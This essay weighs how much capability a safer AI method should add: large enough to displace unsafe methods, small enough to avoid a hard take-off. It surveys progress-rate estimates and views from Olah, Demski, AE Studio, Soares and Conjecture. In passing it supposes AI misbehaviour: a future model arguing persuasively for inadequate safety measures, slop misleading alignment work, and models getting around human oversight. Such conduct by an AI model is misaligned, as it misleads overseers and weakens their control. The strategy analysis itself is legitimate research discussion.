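# How large a capability gain safer AI methods should aim for: outcompeting unsafe methods without causing a hard take-off

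## The question, its two limits and the terms needed

Some researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer by looking for a *safer method*, a way of building AI that makes it easier to understand, steer or verify than equally capable AI built the dominant way. An *unsafe method* produces equally capable AI without that assurance. If the safer method also produces more capable AI for the same money, developers have a selfish reason to adopt it.

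A safer method that performs worse than unsafe ones will go unused, because a company that adopted it would fall behind its rivals. But if the safer method performs far better, it may cause what its inventors wanted to prevent, a rise in AI capability too sudden for anyone to control. The improvement therefore has to be large enough to displace unsafe methods and small enough not to cause that rise, and there may be no improvement that meets both conditions.

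People who accept this description of the problem still disagree about what to do. Some want safer methods to win by outperforming unsafe ones. Others think safety researchers should add as little capability as possible. A third position is to bring capability gains forward so that the later rise is slower, and a fourth is to restrain unsafe methods instead of outcompeting them.

### Measuring a gain

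The *capability gain* of a new method is the factor by which it multiplies the effect of the same computing power. If a lab needed 100 days on its machines to train a system of a given ability, and the new method takes 10, the gain is 10. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes the same approach in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which defines "effective compute" as the efficiency gain multiplied by the computing power used in training. A lab with a tenfold gain is in roughly the position of a lab with ten times as many chips.

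Most real gains are much smaller than that. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes the passage but doubts the yearly total he attaches to it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may be one of the 10x improvements. Epoch AI lists an estimate of roughly 10x for the early ones on science and mathematics tests.

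Expressing a method's gain as a single factor leaves out how the gain changes with scale and whether it adds new abilities. Some methods gain more the larger the system. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at one training size and by 26 at a size thirty times larger. Other methods look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones. Some gains only reduce the computing power needed for known abilities. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, cut the computing power for one early language model by a factor of thirty or forty, but it does not produce a model more capable than the larger one. Matching last year's system with less computing power probably adds less to the danger of a sudden rise in capability than building a system more capable than any before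 it.

### The date, speed and abruptness of take-off

*Take-off* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its date is when the period begins, its speed is how quickly AI gets through it, and its abruptness is whether capability jumps or climbs steadily. A take-off can be very fast without a jump, as in Tom Davidson's forecast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

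A *hard take-off* is one so fast or abrupt that people cannot correct mistakes while it happens. Whether a take-off is hard therefore depends on how quickly people can respond as well as how quickly AI improves. Three years might be enough time if labs and governments can find and fix a fault in weeks, but not if every fix takes two years. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a slow take-off is more likely to end well but is not unambiguously safer, because very capable AI would bring massive economic and technological change well before it became superhuman.

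A capability gain could change the date, speed or abruptness of take-off. If it comes years before take-off, it may only bring the date forward. If it comes when AI systems already do most of the research on their successors, it could speed up further gains and so make take-off faster. Abruptness depends partly on *overhang*, the computing power already available that a new method could use immediately. A new training method can run on existing chips, whereas new data centres take time to build.

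### The condition as an inequality

The capability gain is written g. Making a system safe usually lowers its performance or takes extra time or money, compared with an unsafe system of the same kind. This loss is the *alignment tax*, t. Written as a factor, t = 1 means that safety causes no loss, and t = 2 means that it halves the effect of the computing power. Developers also face a switching cost, s, which covers new software, staff retraining and the risk that an unfamiliar method disappoints. As a factor, s is the advantage that must remain after the tax before a developer will switch.

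A developer who adopts the method multiplies the effect of its computing power by g and loses a factor of t, which leaves g/t. It switches if g/t is greater than s. The *lower limit*, the smallest gain at which developers would switch, is therefore t × s. The *upper limit*, U, is the smallest gain that would cause a hard take-off. Together they give:

**t × s < g < U**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that t = 2, s = 1.5 and U = 10. The lower limit is t × s = 3, so the acceptable range is 3 to 10. A method with a gain of 2.5 leaves developers 1.25 times better off after the tax, which is less than the 1.5 needed, so they ignore it. A gain of 5 leaves them 2.5 times better off, so they switch. Developers would also switch for a gain of 12, but it is above the upper limit and would cause a hard take-off.

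There may be no gain that satisfies both limits. For example, if t = 4 and s = 3, the lower limit is 12, which is above the upper limit U.

Outcompeting unsafe methods is only one way to deal with the tax. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes getting developers to accept the tax from reducing it. Extra capability is a third approach, which offsets the tax without changing its size. Reducing t is unusually attractive because it lowers the bar without bringing anyone closer to U. In the first example, halving t lowers the bar from 3 to 1.5.

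The inequality also compares U with the whole gain, g, although a developer who keeps the safety features gets only g/t. This is the cautious choice, because a reckless developer might remove them and get the whole gain. If the safety features could not be removed, the upper limit would apply to g/t, and the range in the example would widen to 3–20.

### How much time a gain is worth

A tenfold gain is easier to judge when converted into time. If algorithms improve by a factor r each year, a gain of g equals ln g / ln r years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A tenfold gain therefore equals 2.1 years of progress at r = 3 and 1.3 years at r = 6. The invented range of gains from 3 to 10 equals 1 to 2.1 years at the slower rate and 7 to 15 months at the faster one.

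Labs also increase their computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the computing power behind the largest training runs at about 5x a year. Combined with 3x a year from algorithms, this means effective compute at the frontier grows 15x a year, so a tenfold gain equals only about ten months of progress from all sources. That makes the gain seem less alarming than 2.1 years of progress from algorithms alone, but a new method can deliver it all at once, while labs add machines gradually.

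Unsafe methods keep improving after the safer method's release. If none of those improvements carry over to the safer method, then by the same arithmetic a ninefold gain shrinks to threefold after a year at r = 3. Threefold is the lower limit in the example, so there is no longer a reason to switch.

If one developer keeps a new method to itself, the gain becomes a *lead*, the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. A lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others is a *decisive strategic advantage*. Converting a gain into a lead requires setting r to the rate at which followers catch up, which may be considerably higher than the rate at which the frontier advances.

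### How fast algorithms improve

The conversion depends on r, and estimates of r vary widely. The familiar figure of 3x a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves roughly every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study.

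*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and models a system's capability as k log F + b, where F is its training compute and b represents the quality of its algorithms. The average value of k, estimated from models that share a recipe but differ in size, is 0.168. At the frontier, b rises by 0.297 a year, which gives the annual factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

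The estimate of k is the least reliable because it rests on twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. Taken separately, the generations imply 5x, 4x and 20x a year, and the full range is 1x to 50x. When Ho and colleagues look only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central figure rises to 9x, with estimates from 3x to 40x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher numbers. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper estimates how quickly the minimum training compute needed for a given ability falls once somebody has reached that ability. The median across ability levels is 16x a year, and a weighted mean is about 60x. The paper's forecast for the next year is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

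This is catch-up progress, which the full version of the post distinguishes from progress at the frontier. Followers can train on data that the leader's model generates, and they already know that the goal is reachable. The method is also noisy, with slopes for single ability levels ranging from 2x to about 30,000x a year. When a critic objected that two extravagant models drove the result, the author reran the analysis without them, and the weighted mean fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but catch-up well above 3x a year looks fairly solid.

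Anson Ho, the *Rosetta Stone* paper's first author, has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess for all training, including the later phases, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He says this guess might change from day to day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of the organisation's work on the subject, lists no later estimate of the yearly rate.

Other estimates are lower. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a gain of about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer, have been only about 30% a year since 2018.

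| Yearly rate | Basis | A threefold gain is worth | A tenfold gain is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 2.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 3x | Epoch AI, pre-training only | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 6 months | 1 year |
| 20x | MIRI, catch-up only | 4 months | 9 months |

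Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. The low figures leave out better data, and the MIRI figure is for labs following the frontier. A safer method would have to compete with everything labs do to improve their training, including better data, so 3x to 10x seems the fairest comparison for a method that advances the frontier. A figure of 20x may better reflect how quickly rivals could erase a lead.

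### Where the question comes from

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. *Differential development*, for short, means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Bostrom's principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive. It doesn't specify how much better a protective technology must be before people use it, or how much better it can be before it becomes dangerous itself.

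Within AI, Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, made the trade-off fairly explicit in 2019. He accepted that understanding these networks better would probably speed up capabilities. But he thought this would happen only if design based on understanding beat automated trial and error, in which case AI would also be advancing by means that help alignment. His argument ties the adoption of safer methods to faster progress, but it includes no upper limit on the speed-up.

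*AI for AI safety* comes closer to giving a range with its "sweet spot", a zone of capability relevant to deciding when to use AI labour for safety work. But the zone describes how capable AI systems are at a given time, while g is how much capability one new method adds.

Nobody appears to have derived a numerical range for g, or even to have published both limits as a single condition on its size. The inequality is only a way to organize the arguments. Researchers have measured leads between developers and, in some cases, alignment taxes, but any value for U has to come from models of how AI research feeds back on itself.

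## The case for making the safer method the stronger one

If developers will take the fastest path to advanced AI whatever its risks, safety researchers can help most by making a safer path the fastest one. On this view, companies would adopt the safer method for its capability gain, so nobody would have to convince them that AI is dangerous or persuade their rivals to wait.

In 2019, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described many possible paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. These paths differ in length and in how easy the resulting systems are to align. He argued, roughly, that a new path that is both shorter and easier to align is a win, because people who ignore safety and take the shortest path will then end up on a safer one.

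A safer method that also speeds up AI development is an improvement only if the added safety outweighs the lost preparation time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsafe method takes ten years and has a 60% chance of ending well, while the safer method takes eight years and has a 70% chance. The safer method is better, provided that the 70% already accounts for having two fewer years to prepare. If losing those years lowers the chance to 55%, the safer method is worse.

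### Understanding as a way to build better AI

Hubinger was defending the ideas of Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes Olah's hope for "deliberate design", in which researchers would find out why a model works and use that knowledge to improve it, instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever scores well. They would also learn where the model was likely to fail. Olah compared the present situation to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has seen only such bridges may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they had seen a proper structural analysis, they would notice when it was missing.

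Olah expected deliberate design to bring both a speed-up and a safety benefit, or neither. Even if automated trial and error stays ahead, people can still use interpretability to check models before release.

In the comments on Hubinger's account, Olah added that he would be a bit more cautious about this kind of argument if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities. He thought it would help safety well before that happened, because deliberate design was so far behind trial and error. The best example of a capability success he could think of was a study of checkerboard patterns in generated images, which mainly helped make models do what their designers intended.

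One commenter thought Olah was confusing knowledge of what a particular trained model has learned, which is good for safety, with knowledge of why a certain design works, which mostly helps capabilities. Olah replied that knowledge of trained models could lead to better designs. An experiment usually gives a researcher only one or two bits of information, such as whether the score went up or down, and looking inside the model could give far more. His team had found a cluster of neurons in an image-recognition network that detected three-dimensional curvature, which suggested adding neurons there. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

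Olah had also asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Nearly all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. This makes his condition awkward to apply, because labs would become interested in interpretability at about the time it started to accelerate capabilities, which is also when he would become more cautious. He didn't say how much acceleration would be too much.

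Another commenter doubted that the safety benefit would last. Theorists would explain today's best models, experimenters would use the theory to narrow their search, and they would soon find better models that nobody yet understood. Understanding would then always lag behind the best models. A separate worry is that partial understanding may be more dangerous than none.

Olah's most ambitious idea is probably not competitive. Developers would train a "microscope AI" only to predict data, then look inside it to see what it had learned about the world. People would act on that knowledge, and the AI itself would take no actions. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents (AI systems that act by themselves), so he put most of his hopes elsewhere. But according to Hubinger's account, the largest coalition of developers might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some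 time if it had a strong lead over the next largest.

### A technology to switch to

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gave a different reason in 2025 for developing a safer alternative. A lab may see warning signs that its AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A lab that takes those signs seriously gives up a great deal if its only other option is to stop, but less if it can switch to a safer technology. Demski suggested starting from existing demonstrations of unsafe behaviour and building a system that does better on several of the same measures without gaming them.

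A method held ready for an emergency may need a smaller capability gain than one that has to win in ordinary competition. Preparation lowers the switching cost, s, and a serious warning makes carrying on as before less attractive. If preparation cuts s from 3 to 1.5 while the alignment tax, t, stays at 2, the lower limit on the gain falls from 6 to 3.

Demski also wanted AI to act less like a separate agent. Labs could avoid training it with rewards for long chains of actions, and could build tools that help people express their own thoughts instead of writing for them. He compared this to robot arms for disabled people. An arm mounted across the table that spoon-feeds someone is dehumanizing, whereas a prosthetic arm lets people feed themselves.

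### Capability research for the sake of safety

Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) goes further and argues that safety researchers should do some capability research even if it speeds up AI overall. "Slop" is AI output that looks good but is wrong or empty. Demski starts from a scenario by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, in which slop is more likely than deliberate deception by AI to lead to catastrophe. A lab asks an early AI system how to align a far more capable one and gets a plausible but wrong answer that it can't safely test. The lab believes the answer and builds the more capable system.

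If that is the main danger, better reasoning makes people safer. Demski wants AI that uses what it knows wherever it's relevant, can tell what it doesn't know, and corrects its mistakes instead of defending them. Labs have commercial reasons to want this too.

He illustrates the point with an imaginary breakthrough, "belief propagation", which makes a language model apply a fact consistently wherever it is relevant. In one scenario, the inventors keep it secret to avoid accelerating AI. Two years later a future model, GPT-7, argues with superhuman skill for inadequate safety measures. The industry adopts them, and humanity goes extinct soon afterwards. In the other scenario, the inventors publish, and labs replace their current training for reasoning with the new method. GPT-7 then assesses its safety proposals realistically, and AI progress is faster but much safer.

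Critics in the comments replied that this is simply capability research. One argued that AI that produces slop is just AI that works poorly, and that the ability to understand complex subjects correctly is also the main thing still needed for dangerous superintelligence, so developing that ability a day sooner would bring the danger a day closer. The critic added that labs will have to develop it eventually anyway, so safety researchers would gain nothing by hurrying. Another commenter had a better ratio in mind, perhaps three days of progress in abilities useful for safety research for each day of progress in dangerous ones.

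Demski answered that the ratio leaves out how abilities fail. He thinks current methods produce AI that does very well on whatever people can easily test but gets suddenly worse beyond that, so people keep trusting it after they should have stopped. AI that extrapolated better would be more capable but would have fewer of these sudden, hidden drops in performance. He compared the choice to offering magic sneakers to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff. The sneakers make the teenager faster, but they also improve reaction time and judgement.

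Demski's evidence was that the language models of early 2025 gave him proofs that looked convincing but assumed what they were meant to prove. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, which fits the critics' prediction that the labs would fix the problem for their own reasons. But mathematics is an easy case, because a computer can check a formal proof. Nobody can check a plan for aligning superintelligence that way, so convincing mistakes in one could go unnoticed for longer. Demski accepts that his proposal does harm if slop is not what causes the catastrophe.

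Demski and one commenter also disagreed about when to reveal a better method. The commenter preferred to keep it secret until shortly before AI begins to improve itself quickly, then get a lab's attention by demonstrating an efficiency gain of more than tenfold on a small model. Demski thought waiting would make it harder for outsiders to be heard, because training runs would be even more expensive by then.

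### A negative alignment tax

If the safety features themselves make AI more capable, there is no tax to offset. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, calls this a negative alignment tax in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). The tax factor t is then less than 1. At t = 0.5, for example, the safety features double the effect of the computing power. Even a reckless developer would keep them, because removing them would make the system less capable. The upper limit then applies to g/t instead of g, since the version with the safety features is the more capable one.

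AE Studio's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Leading labs adopted RLHF because it made their models more useful. AE Studio also cites OpenAI's o1 models, which did four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). It attributes this improvement to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not just its final answer. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI did not state in its public documentation whether it had trained o1 that way.

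A follow-up, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025), lists ten more examples. In one, models trained on about 50,000 examples to criticise wrong solutions to mathematical problems did as well as models trained on far more data. In another, a model repeatedly recombines and refines its own answers to planning problems. Both are real capability gains, but neither obviously makes a system easier to steer or verify. A third technique reduces a positive alignment tax by limiting how much ability models lose during RLHF. AE Studio concedes that such methods are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligence, and that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight.

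AE Studio had earlier surveyed alignment researchers about the relation between the two kinds of work. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a sample of about 125 people, nearly all of whom responded to a post on the forum LessWrong. AE Studio gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent, defined in a longer version, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, as a researcher who had grant funding at the time. The donations total $3,720, which covers 93 people, so some of the 125 may not have been eligible.

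On a five-point scale, about 70% of respondents somewhat or strongly disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work.

These results show that few alignment researchers support a strict taboo, but they are weak evidence that researchers want to make AI more capable. A commenter noted that the statements are extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, so even someone very worried about capability gains could reject the first statement. More than 60% of the same sample also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues suspect that respondents think AI is already advancing too quickly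 for alignment research to speed it up much. That would make the answers consistent, but neither statement tests it.

The most serious objection to the idea of a negative tax is that it runs together three different quantities:

- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe AI that could transform the world than the nearest dangerous one
- how much harder it is to build the transformative AI that people are likely to build if it has to be safe
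- how much the effort spent on alignment reduces the usefulness of AI on average.

AE Studio's examples are about usefulness, but a technique can make today's chatbots more useful while the first safe transformative AI still takes three years longer to build than the first dangerous one. AE Studio agreed in its reply that greater usefulness does not by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, and said it valued only techniques good enough to draw ambitious developers away from unsafe methods. Such techniques might exist, but RLHF does not show that a whole safer way of building AI would be cheaper than the dominant one.

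Another commenter asked what else a lab could do with the money. A lab that improves performance by 10% with a safety technique still loses out if it could have gained 20% by spending the same amount on ordinary capability research. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain abilities.

### Three candidates

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI that solves problems in humanlike steps, so that people can follow its reasoning and know the limits of what it can do. The system may contain neural networks, but its designers try to keep the parts nobody understands as small as possible. Conjecture argues that this AI could compete without being superhuman, because reliable human-level work that people can check would be valuable enough. Conjecture does not appear to have demonstrated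 such a system that matches a leading language model.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in early 2025. One part would come up with theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an honest estimate of its uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions, which makes it similar in spirit to Olah's microscope. It could speed up scientific research and serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

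Labs could add Scientist AI to their existing agents as a guardrail, so it would not have to outcompete anything. But they would then be running an extra system on top of an unsafe method, and they would need a reason to do so. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. As of late 2026, Scientist AI still appears to be a research programme rather than a rival to the leading models.

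Infra-Bayesianism, the most theoretical of the three, is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making, developed largely by Vanessa Kosoy, for agents whose world is too complicated to model exactly. Roughly, the agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of one and chooses the action with the best worst case. The hope is that developers could prove things about such an agent's behaviour that they can't prove about a neural network. Demski listed scaling it up as one route to a safer technology, and described it as existing theory that would need a "totally groundbreaking implementation".

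Researchers disagree about what that implementation would look like. One commenter expected any competitive version to be a modest change to how labs fine-tune language models, perhaps one that made the models more cautious under uncertainty. In that case, many of the mathematical guarantees might not carry over. Demski thought this showed a lack of imagination. He suggested, in what he called a "super speculative" idea, that networks similar to today's could plan with an explicit model of the world. This might make them more transparent than systems trained by rewarding whole chains of reasoning. The commenter doubted that such a design could quickly catch up with language models, and thought it might be less transparent by default.

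Kosoy did not think a safer language-model agent was a promising route. She wanted to develop the theory of agents first, and declined to discuss practical shortcuts in public because she thought the information might be dangerous. Her caution makes sense if a shortcut would mainly increase capabilities, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the approach could compete.

### Time and precedent

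Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical of Demski's plan because he thought it would be very hard to make a substantially different kind of AI competitive enough. Other hopes seemed more achievable to him. Another commenter saw an over 80% chance that language models with additions or related breakthroughs would lead to AGI within about five years, which would leave little time to start from scratch. Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained.

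Unsafe methods also keep improving while a safer method is in development. If they improve 3x to 10x a year and none of those improvements carry over to the safer method, one that takes three years to develop needs an additional gain of 27x to 1,000x to keep its relative position. A safer method similar to the dominant one has a large advantage, because it can use most of the same improvements.

One commenter argued that unfinished work could still be useful, because once AI systems can do research themselves, people will be able to give them incomplete ideas and ask for the rest. Without those ideas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on. Demski replied that an almost finished alternative, backed by part of the safety community, could change what labs do at the critical moment, whereas ideas that an AI could develop would help only if someone decided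 to use the AI for that purpose.

One of Greenblatt's supporters also raised a historical objection, asking when humanity had ever deliberately developed a safer but slightly less competitive technology and used it to replace a harmful one. Others mentioned leaded petrol, asbestos and ozone-depleting CFCs. But governments restricted those products, so they are better examples of restraining an unsafe technology than of outcompeting it.

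Renewable energy is a closer match, though the commenters argued about it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that renewables had reached about 40% of energy production in the European Union. The sceptic replied that the figure was for electricity, that solar power supplied only about 2% of the world's energy, and that ordinary market forces might explain most of solar's progress. He preferred the example of plastic billiard balls, which replaced ivory ones, and so spared elephants, mainly because plastic was far cheaper.

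The billiard ball example supports making the safer method the stronger one. The sceptic objects to safer technologies that are slightly worse, and this strategy aims for a better one. Timing is the greater difficulty. AE Studio reports that solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 today, which took about half a century.

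## The case for adding as little capability as possible

A safer method that wins by being more capable also brings advanced AI closer. Some researchers think the harm from this would usually outweigh the benefit of the added safety, so they want safety research to add almost no capability, which means keeping g close to 1.

### Enough systems to study already

In late 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote up the views of its head, Nate Soares. Soares thought that ideally everyone would stop doing work that might bring AGI closer until researchers understood alignment better. He didn't expect that to happen, but he thought any researcher or lab could gain the world some time by holding back, even if nobody else did.

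Soares disagreed with the common argument that alignment researchers need capability research to give them realistic systems to study. He thought they already had plenty, because their understanding was far behind the systems of the day. In his view, better systems would give them more to catch up on and less time to do it.

He accepted that greater capability can help alignment research. If someone built AGI tomorrow, researchers could run experiments that are impossible now. But he expected the technology to spread and somebody to destroy the world with it by accident before researchers had learned enough. Some trial and error would have to wait for AGI, and researchers would have a few years at most to do it. They would therefore need most of a plan beforehand, especially since some mistakes would be fatal.

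AI has become far more capable since 2022. Some failures that researchers now study, such as those of AI agents working alone on long tasks, could hardly have appeared in that year's chatbots. This counts somewhat against Soares's argument, but the labs had commercial reasons to build those agents and would probably have done so without help from safety researchers.

Soares said labs that refused to stop should keep their capability results to themselves. He reasoned that secret work would still leak out eventually, but would shorten the remaining time less than published work would. He also advised against announcing that something could be done, even without explaining how. A reader added that knowing something is possible is often the first step to working it out, and Bensinger agreed that such announcements can help rivals a lot.

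### Research that more people can't speed up

Soares also thinks the scarcest resource in alignment research is time, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. His *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these years in parallel, in pieces that last five years each. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces, which can run at the same time but can't be shortened by adding people. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years is then fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of parallel work.

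The spare year sets a limit on the capability gain. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a threefold gain uses up the whole year, and anything larger is fatal. If growth in computing power raises the yearly rate to fifteenfold, the limit is also fifteenfold. This limit is unrelated to a hard take-off, so a gain well below U could still bring the date forward too far.

Studying a model's behaviour is mostly parallel work, since many people can each examine a different part, but finding the right concepts is mostly serial. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of rethinking, and he thinks some fields advance only when a new generation grows up with a half-right theory and moves beyond it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, even if thousands of researchers join once AGI is near. He has also observed that talented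 newcomers to alignment tend to start new lines of research, so quadrupling the number of researchers does not cut the time needed to a quarter.

Some researchers defend their work by saying it produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress. Soares rejects this because the alignment progress is usually work that could be done in parallel, while the capability progress uses up time needed for work that must be done in sequence. He named several leading labs whose work he thought did more harm than good. When a reader asked about Anthropic, which also does interpretability research, he replied in a comment on *A note about differential technological development* that he had listed labs where many people seemed to believe they couldn't do alignment "until we have an AGI in front of us".

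Soares is more favourable to some theoretical research into how agents reason and pursue goals, even though it might advance capabilities. That research does more of the serial work, and if it went far enough to make AI more capable, it would probably have taught people a lot about alignment too. Its researchers are also less likely to publish record-breaking results. Bensinger says that, more generally, Soares thinks capability work could be good in some settings, but not at that time. Neither wants humanity to do without AGI forever, which MIRI's leaders thought would waste nearly all of the future's value.

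The toy model makes the harm from losing two years look more certain than it is. The loss matters only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is 10 years away, the serial work won't be finished even without the delay, and if it is 40 years away, there is enough time despite the delay. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, losing two years cuts the chance of finishing the serial work from 50% to 46%. The project would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of everything else going well from 50% to 55%.

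Some of the work of building AGI may also have to be done in sequence. If so, a safety project that contributes something many other people could have done in parallel will hardly change when AGI arrives. Rough practical methods, without a finished theory, might also be enough to align AI at about human level, which could then help people align the next generation. But these methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, which is much easier in a slow take-off.

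AI systems that do AI research could change the balance between serial and parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if many research steps must be done in sequence, extra copies of an AI researcher add little, which could slow or even prevent an explosion in progress. But the AI could also develop better research judgement much faster than people do. By the same reasoning, a million copies might quickly finish the parallel part of alignment, but only better or faster thinking would shorten the 25 years of serial work. Strong serial limits would at least slow the dangerous acceleration in AI progress too.

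### Two excuses and a higher bar

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) makes a more general case for restraint. It argues that anyone who thinks unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. Some circumstances may require it, but Conjecture rejects two common justifications.

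One defense of work that adds capability is that somebody else would soon do it anyway. Christiano had said this about RLHF, and added that other techniques worked nearly as well and that safety researchers contributed only a small part of total progress. Conjecture replies that few researchers work at the frontier and that, before ChatGPT, they were under little commercial pressure to exploit every good idea. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, was known to a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon for a few years before it became widely known and labs trained their models to do it. Conjecture also says that if every alignment researcher used this excuse, their small contributions would add up.

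It also argues that progress is exponential for a while, so a small gain now can have large effects later. But exponential growth alone does not increase how far a gain brings later milestones forward. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 10% gain brings every later milestone forward by about a month, whether the gain comes early or late. If others would have found the same improvement six months later, milestones after that point arrive no sooner than they would have anyway.

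A capability gain has a growing effect only if it speeds up other discoveries or attracts money. RLHF may have done so. One supporter of strict limits argued that ChatGPT arrived far earlier because alignment researchers at OpenAI had trained models to follow instructions, and that its success drew billions of dollars into AGI. A critic instead blamed ChatGPT's free public release, noting that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before and had used it for research without publicity.

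The other justification is that using the full abilities of existing systems now avoids an overhang and a nasty surprise later. Conjecture answers that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Developers also have no theory of which abilities are safe in which model. An ability that was harmless in one model may be dangerous in the next, so each advance brings a new risk of harm, and that risk grows as advances continue.

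Conjecture compares accelerating AI to stealing. Most people agree that stealing can be right in extreme cases, but want much more than a plausible argument for it. Arguments for capability work deserve extra suspicion because people can earn money and prestige by finding them. A single group can also act on such an argument without anyone else's agreement, so the most optimistic group may decide for everyone. Conjecture therefore demands an overwhelming case, though it gives no figure for how much safety would justify a given gain. Its own plan for cognitive emulation, from the same year, meets this standard most easily if the systems stay at human level and don't advance the frontier.

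### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest that safety researchers improve the "safety-capabilities ratio", roughly how much safer a project makes AI for each unit of general capability it adds. General capability includes accuracy, reasoning and planning on ordinary tasks. Researchers would measure a project's effects on safety and general capability and report them together.

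A project contributes little to safety if it works only by making the model smarter, because other researchers are already doing that. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to make AI safer than it would have become by default. Their more cautious recommendation is to avoid adding general capability at all. The post series *Pragmatic AI Safety* adopts the same rule, on the grounds that safety research that advances capabilities cannot safely take on many more researchers.

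Following the rule may mean splitting a goal into parts. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety researchers work on the other two. They are also wary of training AI on what users prefer, because users prefer smarter models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tells lies its developers miss in 20% of tests. Project A, a lie detector, lowers this to 15% with a capability gain of 1.01. That is 5 percentage points of safety improvement for 1% more capability, a ratio of 5. Project B, a new training method, lowers it to 5% with a capability gain of 1.5. That is 15 points for 50% more capability, a ratio of 0.3. If an ordinary capability gain of the same size would have lowered the rate to 17%, only 12 of project B's 15 points count, and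 its ratio drops to 0.24.

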